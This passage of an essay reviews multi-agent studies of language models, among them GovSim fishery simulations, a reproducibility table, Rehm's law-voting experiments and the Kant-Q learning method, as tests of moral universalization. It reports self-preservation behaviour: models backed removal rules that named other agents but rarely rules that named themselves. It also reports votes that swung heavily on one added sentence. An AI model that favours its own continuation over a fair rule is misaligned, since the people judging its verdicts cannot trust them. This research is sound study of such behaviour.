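For a person, "What if everyone did that?" describes something that will probably never happen, but for a language model it often describes what actually happens, because thousands of copies answer similar messages with the same underlying network. The constitution points out that the choices of these copies are closely correlated, so consistent mistakes add up. If a model misjudges one type of user, for example, it makes the same mistake every time such a user writes to it.

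### Universalizing at the lake

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) prompted language models to universalize. In their simulation, called GovSim, five agents run by the same model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents choose privately how much to catch and then discuss the results. The remaining fish then double, up to that limit, but if fewer than 5 tons are left, the population collapses. When the lake is full, the agents can take 50 tons a month, or 10 tons each, and the stock will still recover.

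Most models emptied the lake almost at once, and did no better with a shared pasture or a polluted river. The best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for the full twelve months in 53 percent of runs. The researchers added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that if everyone took more than a certain amount, there would be less next month. This made the resource last four months longer on average.

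The sentence tells the agents the sustainable amount, which the researchers had calculated, whereas John would have had to work it out himself before using his new hook. The experiment therefore shows that many models act on the result of universalizing when someone else has calculated the sustainable amount, but not that they can apply the test themselves. *Theory of Scene* (2026), which tests another way of getting models to coordinate in GovSim, leaves the sentence out because it would give agents reasoning that they are supposed to produce themselves.

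*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishing experiment with some of the original models and several others.

| Model | Months without the sentence | Months with it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 1 | 1 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3-70B | 2 | 12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12 | 12 |

The sentence helped models in the middle of the range last the year. The weakest models could not use it, and the strongest lasted without it. It still raised GPT-4o's catch from 59 to 97 percent of what the lake could have supplied, because the limit it gave the agents also showed them how much they could safely take.

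A missing fact does not fully explain why the agents overfished. Curvo and colleagues also replaced the lake with a shared house where the agents had to remove rubbish, and kept the mathematics the same. GPT-4o-mini, which had ruined the lake in a month, kept the house habitable for the whole year. The new story helped this model as much as telling it the sustainable catch did. The researchers suggest that models, like people, may respond differently to losses and gains.

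These models are now old. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested eight newer ones, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a version of the fishery where each agent needs seven units of fish a month to stay in the game. Five agents need 35 units and a full lake can spare 50, but only 52.5 percent of runs lasted twelve rounds without any agent starving. Rehm did not use the universalization sentence and changed several rules, so this figure doesn't show whether the sentence would help. Several of the eight models are also small and cheap. But the result fits a remark in *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) that stronger reasoning does not reliably produce cooperation.

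Rehm's agents could also propose laws and vote on them, which came close to a direct test of universalizability. An agent would write a general rule for removing members of the group, and a preview then showed whom the rule would remove. Qwen 3.5 122B voted for its own rule 85 percent of the time when the preview named another agent, and 3 percent of the time when it named the agent that wrote the rule. Seven of the eight models showed the same tendency. A vote need not express a moral judgement, since an agent could vote out of self-interest against a rule it judged right. But if a model's answer is that the group ought to adopt the rule, its designers can swap the names and check whether the answer changes. They can repeat this thousands of times, which would be hard to do with a human judge.

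They should also vary the wording. In a separate experiment in which agents voted on a fixed law, Rehm found that adding one sentence could raise agents' approval of their own removal from 2.5 percent to 91 percent. When a model's verdict depends this much on wording, evaluators need to decide which of its verdicts to count before they ask whether the verdict is correct.

### Building the test into the learning

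Designers could instead train agents to universalize from the start. *Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) describes a learning method based on the question of which action an agent would want all the agents to take.

The difference between ordinary learning and Kant-Q is easiest to see in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting earns more points whatever the other player does, so an ordinary learning program that treats the other player as part of its environment learns to defect. An agent using Kant-Q records results only from rounds in which both players made the same choice, so it learns that mutual cooperation earns 3 points and mutual defection earns 1, and it cooperates.

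The agent needs only the state of the game, its own reward, and a signal showing whether everyone chose the same action. It never learns what the others received or wanted. Bharadwaj and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, all the agents reach the same estimates and a policy that none of them would want everyone to replace with another. They also report that the method worked in the GovSim fishery with up to 200 agents.

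With that many agents, rounds in which all agents take the same action are rare unless somebody arranges them. If ten agents choose between two actions at random, they all match once in 512 rounds on average. With 200 agents this would practically never happen, so the researchers have large groups experiment in step.

The method needs no knowledge of other minds because it applies only to symmetric games, in which the players have the same options and their rewards do not depend on who they are. Each agent can therefore infer from its own reward what everyone else would get if they all acted alike, without comparing one person's preferences with another's. Copies of one AI system may well play such games. However, an agent that cooperates because it would want everyone to cooperate gets nothing if its partner defects, and Bharadwaj and colleagues acknowledge that their method is vulnerable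 to this.

The game between A and B is asymmetric. B can jail A or let him off, and A, who has no money, can do neither to B. The question of which action B would want them both to take has no answer, because they do not have the same actions to choose from.
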